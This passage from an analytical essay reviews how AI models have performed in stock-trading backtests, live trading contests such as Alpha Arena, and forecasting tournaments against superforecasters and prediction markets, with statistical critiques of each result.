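| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

The three parts don't add up to the total return, partly because the total comes from each model's median run, while the parts are averages over its runs. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the ten models without a negative alpha, and its alpha of 0.2% over more than two years is practically zero. The four models with the worst alpha also traded far more than the rest.

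If a model chose the right style because it foresaw, for example, that volatile shares were about to do well, this method would attribute the profit to style rather than alpha. But all ten models profited from style, and the best and worst performers had broadly similar leanings, which looks more like a shared tendency that happened to be profitable than like foresight. Some conventional machine-learning models trained on Chinese share prices did about as well as the best language model, and one returned 86.6%.

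Klement's title still claims more than the study can show. The models received no news, accounts or information about what any company did. Hiding the companies' names keeps a model from recalling what happened next, but it also keeps the model from using the general knowledge that makes a language model different from a random forest. If one of these models had earned a large alpha, that would have shown that it was unusually good at finding patterns in numbers, but it would have been very little evidence about whether the model understood the world.

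Wang's test, which kept the news, had six small and mid-size models trade 56 large American companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026, with both real and disguised names in each period. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. Only a very large edge would have been detectable in a single run, because the typical error in its alpha was about seven percentage points a year. But Wang also compared the shares in 9,101 individual trades with random replacements from the same industry on the same day, and the models' choices were about as good as the replacements.

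The five models that traded regularly all favored shares with good headlines, but the headlines had almost no relation to returns over the following week. When Wang gave two of the models no headlines, or headlines about the wrong company, their returns hardly changed. Other traders had probably acted on news about these large companies before the models could.

PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that JPMorgan built eight AI agents to move money between investments as market conditions changed. All eight beat both the bank's own rule-based model and a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. When shares rise, an agent can beat that mix just by holding more shares. Eight successes over the same period are also much weaker evidence than eight successes in different periods, especially if the agents' training data covered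 that period. The bank's strategists warned against treating the results as proof that AI can consistently beat markets, and said they were wary of letting an agent decide how to divide a portfolio.

### Errors that an economist can predict

Researchers can also study how a model forecasts returns without asking it to trade. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the task from 1,283 past contests in which people had ranked ten shares by expected performance over the next week. The model saw each share's returns for the previous 12 weeks, but not its name.

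Shares show momentum over several months but are more likely to reverse over a week or so. GPT-4o predicted that the latest winners would keep rising, so its rankings tended to be the reverse of what happened. The human players made the same mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed a similar pattern when the researchers asked them to forecast the whole market. Telling GPT-4o to avoid human biases did not eliminate the error. The most successful prompt, which had it review a well-known study of the error and then rewrite its own instructions, reduced the error by about 30%.

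GPT-4o's forecasts were also too optimistic and overconfident. In a sample of 500 cases, it forecast an average return of 2.0% a month, when the shares had earned 1.4% in the past and went on to earn 1.1%. When asked for a range that should contain the true return 80% of the time, it gave ranges that did so 69% of the time. Ranges taken directly from the shares' past returns did better, at 78%.

In Yudkowsky's terms, these forecasts are not efficient relative to an economist with a spreadsheet, because the economist can predict that they will probably be too high and too favorable to last week's best-performing stocks. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may make smaller errors. But a model that learns from human writing can pick up the mistakes of the investors it is meant to outperform.

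### Picking the direction and sizing the bet

Elm Wealth's "crystal ball" game, which defeated most of its human players, has since become a test for AI. Players see the front page of the Wall Street Journal a day early, with any mention of market moves blacked out. They bet on American shares and government bonds, and can borrow to bet many times what they own. Everyone starts with $1 million and sees 15 front pages, one from each year between 2008 and 2022.

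Elm Wealth first tried the standard versions of four models. Claude finished with an average of $2.6 million and ChatGPT with $1.5 million. Grok roughly broke even, and Gemini lost half its money. Five expert traders, including the head of trading at a large bank and the founder of a major hedge fund, had averaged $2.3 million. The traders were about as good as Claude and ChatGPT at guessing the market's direction, but most of them sized their bets more sensibly.

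The more advanced version of Gemini shows how much the size of a bet matters. It guessed the direction correctly 55% of the time and earned an average of 8.3% per round, yet it lost almost half its money. Its bets were so large that the volatility of its returns was 53.3% per round, and the drag from volatility outweighed the average gain:

growth per round ≈ average return − ½ × volatility² = 8.3% − ½ × (53.3%)² ≈ −6%

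If Gemini had made the same guesses but cut every bet by 70%, its average return would have fallen to 2.5% and its volatility to 16%. Its money would then have grown by about 1.2% per round.

Elm Wealth then told the models to "read" its own book on how much to invest and had them play again. The table compares the advanced versions of three models. Bets are in multiples of the player's wealth.

| Model | Correct direction, before and after | Average bet on shares, before and after | Final wealth, before and after |
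|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 68%, 65% | 5.2, 1.7 | $3.3 million, $1.4 million |
| ChatGPT | 63%, 62% | 6.1, 1.1 | $2.8 million, $1.2 million |
| Gemini | 55%, 58% | 14.6, 3.3 | $0.5 million, $1.3 million |

All three models bet much less, but their guesses were about as good as before. This is strong evidence that picking the direction and sizing the bet are separate skills. The models gave excellent answers when Elm Wealth asked them how much to bet on a biased coin, but failed to apply the same reasoning to shares and bonds. Someone who looked only at final wealth would have ranked Gemini's forecasts far too low in the first game, and would have thought Claude had become much worse at forecasting in the second.

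The models' guesses may be less impressive than they look. All 15 days came before the models' training ended, so the models may have remembered what happened. Elm Wealth monitored most of the models' written reasoning for signs of cheating, but Llama's one-word answer about Kodak shows that a model can recall an outcome without writing any reasoning. The models also played the same 15 days repeatedly, so there were only about 30 different bets to get right. The best version of Claude got roughly two-thirds right, equivalent to 20 of 30 bets, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. And the game supplies the news in advance, so it tests whether a model understands how markets react to events, not whether it can foresee them.

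### Prices that don't fight back

Backtests can identify strategies worth testing more rigorously. *AlphaPilot* (2026) trains AI agents to search for formulas that predict which Chinese shares will rise. On shares from the index that Zhu and colleagues used, the agents' formulas returned 42.9% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5, while models that simply followed a prompt returned 0.6%, 6.9% and 22.8%. A firm could paper trade the best formulas at little cost and drop those that fail.

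Sury points out that a fast search also produces more formulas that succeed by luck, so the number the AI tried matters even more. Sury and a student have built a system that logs every step, which would let an investigator count the attempts.

Other traders can respond to an AI only in trials that run forward in time, so even a careful backtest cannot show how they would have responded. In a backtest, the AI buys at recorded prices, and the sellers' decisions are already fixed. Wang's simulator adds a cost that rises with the size of the order, which is a reasonable guess at how a large purchase would have moved the price. But other traders still cannot copy the AI's strategy, as usually happens when alpha decay begins, or study its habits and trade against it. If thousands of people let the same model trade for them, and it always bought the shares that rose last week, a hedge fund could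 buy those shares first and sell them to the model at a higher price.

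## Live trials of AI traders in stocks and cryptocurrency

Live trials avoid look-ahead contamination because the outcomes don't exist yet when the AI trades. Nof1 used real money in its contest, Alpha Arena. Most other experimenters have relied on paper trading, which costs less, but other traders can't respond to simulated trades.

### Alpha Arena

The first season lasted 17 days from 18 October 2025. The six models each had $10,000 to trade perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall. They could bet up to 20 times the money they put down, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model the latest prices and the state of its account, and the model decided whether to open, hold or close a position.

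Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek's model gained 5%. By Sina's figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also reports a 63% loss for OpenAI's model. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which cites Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, lists the same two winners but puts Claude's loss at 42% and GPT-5's at 59%. By either set of figures, the six accounts together lost 28% to 30% of their money.

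The standings changed quickly. While the contest was still running, Bruce reported on the site ChainCatcher that Grok was up by nearly 40%. Claude was up 23% on 20 October, when Nof1 recorded it holding positions worth more than seven times its account. If its automatic sell orders had failed then, a fall of about 13% in the three coins it held would have wiped out the account. The market turned down around 22 October, and Claude had little protection because it hardly ever bets on falling prices.

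Qwen's win is weak evidence of skill. If it held, on average, positions worth twice its account in coins with a volatility of 50% a year, luck would typically move its result by about 22% in 17 days (2 × 50% × √(17/365)), which is what it gained. Nof1 published no comparison with simply holding bitcoin. A trader would need a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 9 to reach a t-statistic of 2 in such a short contest.

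Nof1 then moved to shares in its season 1.5, which began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that tracked the Nasdaq-100 index and the share prices of six technology companies, including Tesla and Nvidia. Each model entered four contests with $10,000 in each, for the total of $320,000 reported in ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*. One contest had no special rules, one imposed strict limits on losses, one showed the models their rivals' results, and one let them borrow more.

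The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only six made a profit, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 had the best result, a 35% gain in the contest where it could see its rivals. It averaged 12% over all four contests, so it must have averaged under 5% in the other three.

Trading too often probably explains many of the losses. Grok made 158 trades in the contest it won, while Qwen made 1,418. If each trade had been as large as the account and had cost 0.05% of the amount traded, trading costs would have consumed about 8% of Grok's money and half of Qwen's. Yet Qwen had won the first season with only 43 trades. Nof1 had found in test runs that small changes to a model's instructions could greatly change how it traded. A trading record therefore reflects both the model and its instructions, and the same model with different instructions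 might get a very different result.

Azhang told Bloomberg that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need an elaborate supporting system to have a chance. He said they are good at research but poor at weighing the many things that move a share price. Nof1 plans to sell a system for building AI trading agents, so it has an interest in people believing that models need such support. But it also had reason to want the models to do better in its own contest.

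### Contests on paper

Agent Market Arena is a contest in which AI agents make one decision a day about each of four assets: shares in Tesla and the drug company BioMarin, and the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the contest's first two months. The researchers tested four agent designs on up to five models. Some designs split the work between several copies of a model playing different roles.

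The most striking result was a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla, from a single-agent design running on GPT-4.1. Over two months this gives a t-statistic of 6.47 × √(2/12) ≈ 2.6. However, Tesla's shares rose so steadily that an investor who just held them had a Sharpe ratio of 6.00 and gained 47%, compared with the agent's 41%. The agent's main advantage was that its largest fall was smaller, at 4.4% compared with 6.3%.

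Four designs, five models and four assets allow up to 80 combinations. The luckiest of 80 unrelated unskilled traders would be expected to reach a t-statistic of about 2.5. The same agent did less well on other assets, gaining 4% on BioMarin, whose shares fell by 7%, and losing 3% on bitcoin, which rose slightly. Its returns did not include trading costs.

Qian and colleagues conclude that an agent's design affects its results more than the model inside it. If so, a good trading record is better evidence of the designers' skill than of the model's general ability. But the model can matter too. In their results, the design that gained 41% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 gained only 11% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

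*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models on a more realistic task. Over 50 days, each model divided its money between cash and 15 American stocks and, separately, between cash and ten contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. The models could read recent news as well as prices. The models that ranked highest on LMArena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, were not the best traders.

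This finding seems to count against the idea that trading profit reveals general ability, but 50 days is too short to be sure. If those were all trading days, luck would typically move a yearly Sharpe ratio by about 2.2. A smarter model whose true Sharpe ratio was one point higher than a rival's would still finish behind the rival more than a third of the time. Yu and colleagues also let the models trade for free, which is unrealistic for event contracts, where the gap between buying and selling prices can be wide.

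### A thousand companies rated every day

Chen and Pu (2026), two finance researchers at Peking University, ran a much broader trial in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*. On each trading day from April 2025 to January 2026, they had an AI model rate every company in the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand of the largest American companies. They collected nearly 156,000 sets of ratings. The model searched the web itself, including posts on X, without any news chosen by the researchers, and scored each share from −5 to +5 before the market opened.

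A portfolio of each day's 20 highest-scoring shares gained about 50% over the nine months, compared with 26% for the index. Chen and Pu calculated the portfolio's alpha by subtracting from its return the rewards for six known kinds of risk, including the risk of holding small companies and shares that have recently risen. They report an alpha of 0.184% a day (t-statistic 2.46), or about 46% a year, which would be extraordinary in a market of heavily traded shares.

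The paper's figures are inconsistent, though. Its tables show an alpha of 0.334% a day with a t-statistic of 2.96, and a Sharpe ratio of 3.23, compared with 2.43 in the text. The average daily return in the tables would compound to more than 70% over the 158 days they cover, not 50%. The text and the tables probably come from different versions of the data, and Chen and Pu call the draft preliminary.

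The portfolio's beta is also suspiciously low, at about 0.3. Twenty large American companies would normally move much more closely with the market. The beta may be low because Chen and Pu measured the portfolio's returns from one morning's opening to the next, while the standard published market returns run from one day's close to the next. If they didn't correct for this mismatch, their method would underestimate the beta and count part of the market's rise as alpha.

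A rough check is to assume a beta of 1 for the portfolio and subtract the index's return. The gap between 50% and 26% is about 0.11% a day. If the standard error stayed the same, the t-statistic would fall from 2.46 to about 1.5, or from 2.96 to about 2 using the figures in the tables. This would still be some evidence of skill, but much weaker evidence than the headline result.

The model's 20 lowest-rated shares did not reliably do worse than their risk would predict. Chen and Pu suggest this is because good news about a company is usually clear, while companies disguise bad news and optimists on social media add to the confusion. Another possibility, which credits the model with less skill, is that it gave high ratings to popular, fast-growing companies in a year when they did well. The portfolio was weighted heavily towards such companies. The alpha calculation adjusts for this, but it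 uses a broad average of growth shares, which may not match the ones the model chose.

Chen and Pu also argue that success in this test shows an ability that extends "far beyond finance", to any field that requires making sense of disputed, fast-changing information. That is plausible, since the model found and read its own sources. But they tested it only on shares, and they always switched to the latest version, so no single model produced the whole record.

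### Picks compared with random picks

MarketSenseAI is a commercial system in which four AI agents study a company's news, accounts, share price and economic conditions, and a fifth combines their reports into a recommendation. *Signal or Noise in Multi-Agent LLM-based Stock Recommendations?* (Fatouros and Metaxas, 2026) tested whether the system's "strong buy" recommendations were better than random choices. The evaluation is not independent, because Fatouros also co-wrote a description of the system's design.

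Every month from September 2024 to March 2026, researchers simulated investing equally in the stocks that MarketSenseAI rated strong buys, about 35 on average out of 467 large American companies. They compared the results with 10,000 random portfolios that held the same number of stocks each month. MarketSenseAI's picks gained 46.8% over the 19 months, compared with 21.6% for holding all 467 stocks equally. Only about 30 of the 10,000 random portfolios did as well as MarketSenseAI's picks.

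This comparison accounts for a general rise in the market and for any unusual return from holding equal amounts of large and small companies, because both help the random portfolios as much as the real one. But it probably understates the role of luck. Random picks are spread across many industries, so their good and bad luck mostly cancels out, while the system favoured particular industries at particular times. Banks and other financial companies made up 22% of its picks overall and about 25% in the first six months, compared with 15% of the companies it could choose from.

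Shares in one industry tend to rise and fall together, so a portfolio that favours an industry swings more than a random one. Fatouros and Metaxas also ran an ordinary regression, which uses the portfolio's actual swings to estimate how much of the return could be luck. It gave an alpha of 1.18% a month with a t-statistic of only 1.45. The standard error of that alpha is about twice as large as the random portfolios imply.

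Other details also raise doubts. The picks beat the average share in only 11 of the 19 months. When every recommendation is counted equally, strong buys rose 1.47% in the following month, compared with 1.15% for the average share. The portfolio's lead is larger, at about one percentage point a month, because it gives a month with few picks as much weight as a month with many. Much of the lead therefore came when the portfolio held few shares.

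Shares that the system marked "strong sell" rose 2.98% in the following month, about twice as much as the strong buys. The system made only 180 such recommendations, too few for a firm conclusion. Still, Chen and Pu's model also failed to identify losers, and an AI that understood companies well should presumably recognise some bad ones.

A second test covered 94 of the largest companies over 35 months, longer than any other live record here. The picks gained 93% and the average share gained 63%, but about one in six random portfolios did as well. The system recommended only about ten of these companies a month, so luck could affect the result more. Any edge MarketSenseAI has is too small for three years of data from the largest companies to establish.

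### FutureSearch's year-long portfolio

FutureSearch tried to forecast how much each company would earn rather than how its share price would move next. In *Forecasting Stock Revenue and Margins 5-10 Years Out*, FutureSearch describes using dozens of AI agents to research each company. The system then forecast the company's revenue, profit margin and payments to shareholders five and ten years ahead. Most of the computing went into research on the present, because FutureSearch believes good research matters more than good judgement about probabilities. One analysis of the S&P 500 cost at least $10,000.

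The firm used its forecasts of 5 August 2025 to build a paper portfolio. Within each industry, it bought the company that looked most undervalued and bet against the half that looked most overvalued, with equal amounts on each side. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports that in May 2026 the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and an alpha of 21% a year. Over about nine months, that Sharpe ratio gives a t-statistic of about 2.7 (3.1 × √0.75).

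By 10 August 2026, the good evidence of skill seen in May had largely disappeared. FutureSearch now reported a Sharpe ratio of 1.45 for the portfolio, slightly below the S&P 500's 1.51. The portfolio had gained 27.5% in a year, compared with 23.5% for the index, and its yearly alpha had fallen to 10.9%.

The portfolio's beta was 0.51, so despite the equal amounts on each side it still gained when the market rose. Its volatility was 14.5%, and the index's was 13.3%, so the part of its volatility unrelated to the market was

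√(14.5² − (0.51 × 13.3)²) ≈ 12.8%

The t-statistic of its alpha after one year is therefore only 10.9 / 12.8 ≈ 0.85. A trader with no skill would do at least this well about one time in five.

One year of share prices is a poor test of forecasts that run to 2035, because even if the forecasts were right, other investors might take several years to notice. The portfolio is also based on a single set of forecasts, so it can't show whether FutureSearch would keep finding new opportunities as old ones disappeared. To its credit, the firm kept publishing its results after they got worse.

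### The records side by side

The table compares the trials. "Best or selected result" means the winning model's result in a contest and the tested portfolio's result elsewhere. The t-statistics are for alpha unless otherwise noted.

| Trial | AI traders | Money | Length | Benchmark return | Best or selected result | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | 6 models | Real | 17 days | None given | +22% | About 1, estimated from total return |
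| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | 8 models, 4 contests each | Real | 2 weeks | None given | +35% | Unknown |
| Agent Market Arena, Tesla only | 4 designs, up to 5 models | Paper | 2 months | +47% | +41% | 2.6 for total return |
| LiveTradeBench | 21 models | Paper | 50 days | Not compared here | Not compared here | Unknown |
| Chen and Pu | Latest version of one model | Paper | 9 months | +26% | About +50% | 2.5 or 3.0; about 1.5 or 2 with a beta of 1 |
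| MarketSenseAI, 467 companies | 5 agents | Paper | 19 months | +22% | +47% | 1.45 |
| MarketSenseAI, 94 companies | 5 agents | Paper | 35 months | +63% | +93% | About 1, against random picks |
| FutureSearch | Many research agents | Paper | 12 months | +23.5% | +27.5% | 0.85 |

All three broad trials finished ahead of their benchmarks, which mildly supports the idea that AI can pick shares. They can't be counted as three independent results, because they overlapped in time and the AIs all chose from large American companies. Favouring the same popular shares could have raised returns in all three.

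### Other explanations for the gains

The most obvious possible explanation for these results is the rise in technology shares, which led the market for much of this period. It accounts for almost all of Agent Market Arena's best result, because the agent was trading Tesla while Tesla rose by 47%. It may also account for part of Chen and Pu's result. FutureSearch's portfolio was less exposed to the rise because it bet for and against companies in the same industry, but it could still have gained by choosing the companies within each industry that profited most from spending on AI.

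Small companies are a less likely explanation. A paper trader can buy their shares without pushing up the price, but the three broad trials used only large companies, and Chen and Pu's portfolio did not behave like a portfolio of smaller companies.

Trading costs matter most for strategies that trade often. Chen and Pu's portfolio replaced about 57% of its shares every day. They estimate that costs would reduce the alpha by less than a tenth, because the gap between buying and selling prices for these shares is only about 0.02%. At the 0.05% cost used in earlier examples, total costs would be about 0.06% a day, a third of the alpha reported in the text, and a large fund would pay more.

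MarketSenseAI changes its picks only monthly, so if its edge was real, it would probably cover the trading costs. FutureSearch hardly traded at all, but its figures leave out commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares in the 231 companies it bet against. Borrowing costs are normally low for large companies, so they would probably reduce the alpha without removing it.

Every encouraging record in the table comes from paper trading, and the only contest with real money, Alpha Arena, ended in heavy losses. Real money may not explain the difference, because Alpha Arena also allowed much more borrowing, gave its models less information in the first season, and had them make decisions every few minutes instead of once a day or once a month. A fair comparison would run one of the slower strategies with real money for at least a year.

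### Trials that nobody publishes

The luckiest of 100 unskilled traders would reach about Chen and Pu's lower t-statistic, and the luckiest of 300 to 400 would reach about the higher one. Chen and Pu collected their data as they went and rated every company, so they had less room than most to hide failures. But if a few hundred people tried something similar and only the successful ones wrote papers, results like theirs would appear even if none of them had any skill.

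Public contests are less selective evidence because their organisers usually publish the losers' results too. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, compared 11 of them. ThinkAdvisor reports that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. Reporting only the winners would therefore have made all 11 contests look like successes for AI. In a rising market, making money is also easier than beating a benchmark.

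Moran thinks the same agents would do better inside a large hedge fund, with access to proprietary research and cheaper trading. That seems likely, but better results there would be evidence of the fund's advantages as much as of the model's intelligence.

Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no AI trading bot with a lasting edge, but he expects the owners of the first successful ones to keep quiet. The public record may therefore leave out the best AI traders and exaggerate the skill of those it includes. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so the public trials can't rule out that someone privately owns an exceptional AI trader.

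### Newer models

The models in these trials are already old. Alpha Arena's first season used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of Agent Market Arena's models were older. Doug Clinton, who runs a fund that uses language models, says that each new release tends to do better on a test his firm publishes. In the test, ten models use company filings, analysts' forecasts and up to ten web searches to predict which way earnings estimates will go. ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, the best result so far.

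Judging that score requires knowing how often a simple rule, such as always predicting a rise, would have been right. Good earnings forecasts also don't guarantee alpha, because the share price may already reflect them. But if models keep improving at this task while other investors do not, the models should eventually find some mispriced shares.

None of the trials in the table tested a model released in autumn 2026. Nof1 plans a second season with longer trials, web search and comparisons with simple strategies such as buying and holding, but Sina reported that it had not begun by 27 November. The season will focus on a model that Nof1 is developing, so it may provide little evidence about the leading general-purpose models.

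## AI in forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Forecasting tournaments are a broader test than share trading because their questions have little in common, whereas an AI trader could pick shares well while knowing little about anything except companies. In spring 2026, the online forecasting platform Metaculus asked AI systems about elections, health, space and nuclear risk, as well as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares. The statistical search that Medallion relied on needs long price histories, which don't exist for a one-off event such as a coup.

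The research that AI forecasters do varies with the question. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that, for one question, an AI agent from the start-up Preseen read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

A tournament can also produce evidence faster than a portfolio, since a hundred questions give a hundred results within months, but these results are only partly independent. For example, in February 2026 FutureSearch listed the 30 contracts on which its AI's forecasts differed most from prices on Kalshi, an American prediction market, and five concerned Greenland.

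### From a better probability to a profit

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. In this invented example, an AI trader buys one contract on each of three questions, choosing "yes" when its probability is above the price and "no" when it is below.

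| Question | Price | AI's forecast | Outcome | Squared gap, price | Squared gap, AI | AI's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the government fall this year? | 60% | 80% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.04 | +40 cents |
| Will the central bank cut rates in June? | 40% | 30% | No | 0.16 | 0.09 | +40 cents |
| Will the ceasefire last until May? | 60% | 70% | No | 0.36 | 0.49 | −60 cents |
| Brier score or total profit | | | | 0.227 | 0.207 | +20 cents |

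The AI was further off than the price on the ceasefire but still has the better Brier score, and it made 20 cents on the $1.80 it staked. Three questions prove nothing, of course. Over many questions, a forecaster's average score tends towards

expected Brier score = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

where f is the forecast and q is the best probability that anyone could have given at the time. The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is unavoidable, so if q is 30%, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21.

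The expected profit on a "yes" contract that pays $1 is q, the true probability of the event, minus the price. If the contract costs 40 cents and q is 50%, a trader who knows this earns 10 cents on average, or 25% of the stake. The trader's Brier score is better than the market's by only 0.1² = 0.01 on average. Tiny differences in Brier scores can therefore be worth a lot of money, although the trader's advantage must be large enough to cover trading costs. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between buying and selling prices in these markets is often 2 to 5 cents.

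### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the rest ask about data series such as economic statistics and share prices. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

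The best system came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. A test for a difference in accuracy between this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are too high to show a difference, but they don't rule one out. Even so, the result came a little earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute had projected. Its earlier post *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters about a year of AI progress ahead and projected parity for November 2026.

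*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that the human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024 and none since. The newest AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

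Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, adds in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 group worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and research has found that teams do better than individuals. The objection is fair, even though the company has a commercial interest in making it.

The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published the results by early December. The blogger Scott Alexander still cited the July comparison on 19 November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

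### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison. It gives the same new questions to a team of professional forecasters, called Pros, and a team of AI systems, called bots, and it hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It chooses the ten bots on the team by their results on other questions, so a bot can't be selected for lucky forecasts on the questions used in the comparison. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

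| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros have won every season, but their lead has almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest season, so the data are compatible with equal skill. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

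Averaging the forecasts of several good bots seems to help. In the spring season, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, and small teams of bots scored around −2. Including weaker bots removes the gain, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.1.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest of about 50 questions a season in which people and bots compete as individuals. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. On 20 August, while that contest was still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville.

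One good season doesn't show much, because luck has a large effect over 50 questions. Partway through the summer, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots was 40th. But the best bots came close to the best people in both the Cup and the team contest, which use different rules.

De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He now thinks he overrated judgement. People rely on it partly because they lack the time for a full analysis, but an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. He still finds that AI agents are sometimes overconfident and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters make.

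### Forecasting the results of an action

An AI that makes plans needs to predict what would happen if it took a particular action. Tournament questions are mostly about what will happen, which is easier to predict. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to think the systems are still behind top superforecasters.

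These abilities are hard to test, because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Until such tests produce results, a high tournament score is better evidence that an AI understands where events are heading than that it could steer them.

### Matching superforecasters but not the market

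A forecast earns nothing if the market price is already as accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the hedge fund Bridgewater built to compete with both good forecasters and market prices. Several AI agents research a question independently, each choosing its next search based on what it has found. A supervising agent then runs further searches to resolve their disagreements. Finally, a formula moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models hedge too much. They might answer 60% when 85% would be right.

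The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 498 questions | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | Not available |
| Market questions from ForecastBench, 76 questions | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| Heavily traded markets, 1,610 questions | 0.1258 | Not available | 0.1106 |

The system matched the superforecasters and beat the market price on ForecastBench's market questions, but it could see that price and adjust it. Without the price it scored about 0.085, still better than the market. In the third test, which was harder, the price was clearly more accurate than the system on questions about politics, economics and technology from markets where traders had exchanged at least 5,000 contracts. The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610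 independent questions would.

Alur and colleagues also found that combining their forecasts with the price gave better results than the price alone. A forecaster that is worse than the market can still improve on it if the two make different mistakes. When a mix gives the AI a weight of w and the price a weight of 1 − w, its Brier score is exactly

(1 − w) × price's score + w × AI's score − w(1 − w) × D

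where D is the average squared difference between the two probabilities. The AI's score was 0.0152 worse than the price's, so giving it a small weight helps if D is larger than that, which means that the two typically differ by more than about 12 percentage points. Suppose they differ by 20 points, so that D is 0.04. The best mix then gives the AI a weight of 31% and scores about 0.107. It also differs from the price by about 6 points, worth some 6 cents a contract, and the gap between buying and selling prices could take much of that.

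Dominus applied the market test to ForecastBench. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that the forecasters saw, but the calculation uses a price from ten days later, which was more accurate. The test is therefore harsher than described, but it is still the right test of trading skill because traders cannot buy at an earlier price.

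Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and either would have passed an ordinary significance test if tested alone. Dominus argues that it is fair to test them separately because other people had singled them out in advance. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were part of the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it had topped the same leaderboard.

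AI systems that can see market prices may rely heavily on them. A system can match the market by copying its prices, but it can't make money that way. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI matched the market on American interest-rate decisions while relying largely on market data.

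### Six models with real money

Zhang and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models could profit from their forecasts with little help. From 12 January to 9 March 2026, six models each traded $10,000 of real money on Kalshi. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received prices and the state of its account and decided whether to trade. It could search the web and make notes, and could put at most 15% of its account into one market. From 9 February, the models also traded on Polymarket.

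| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
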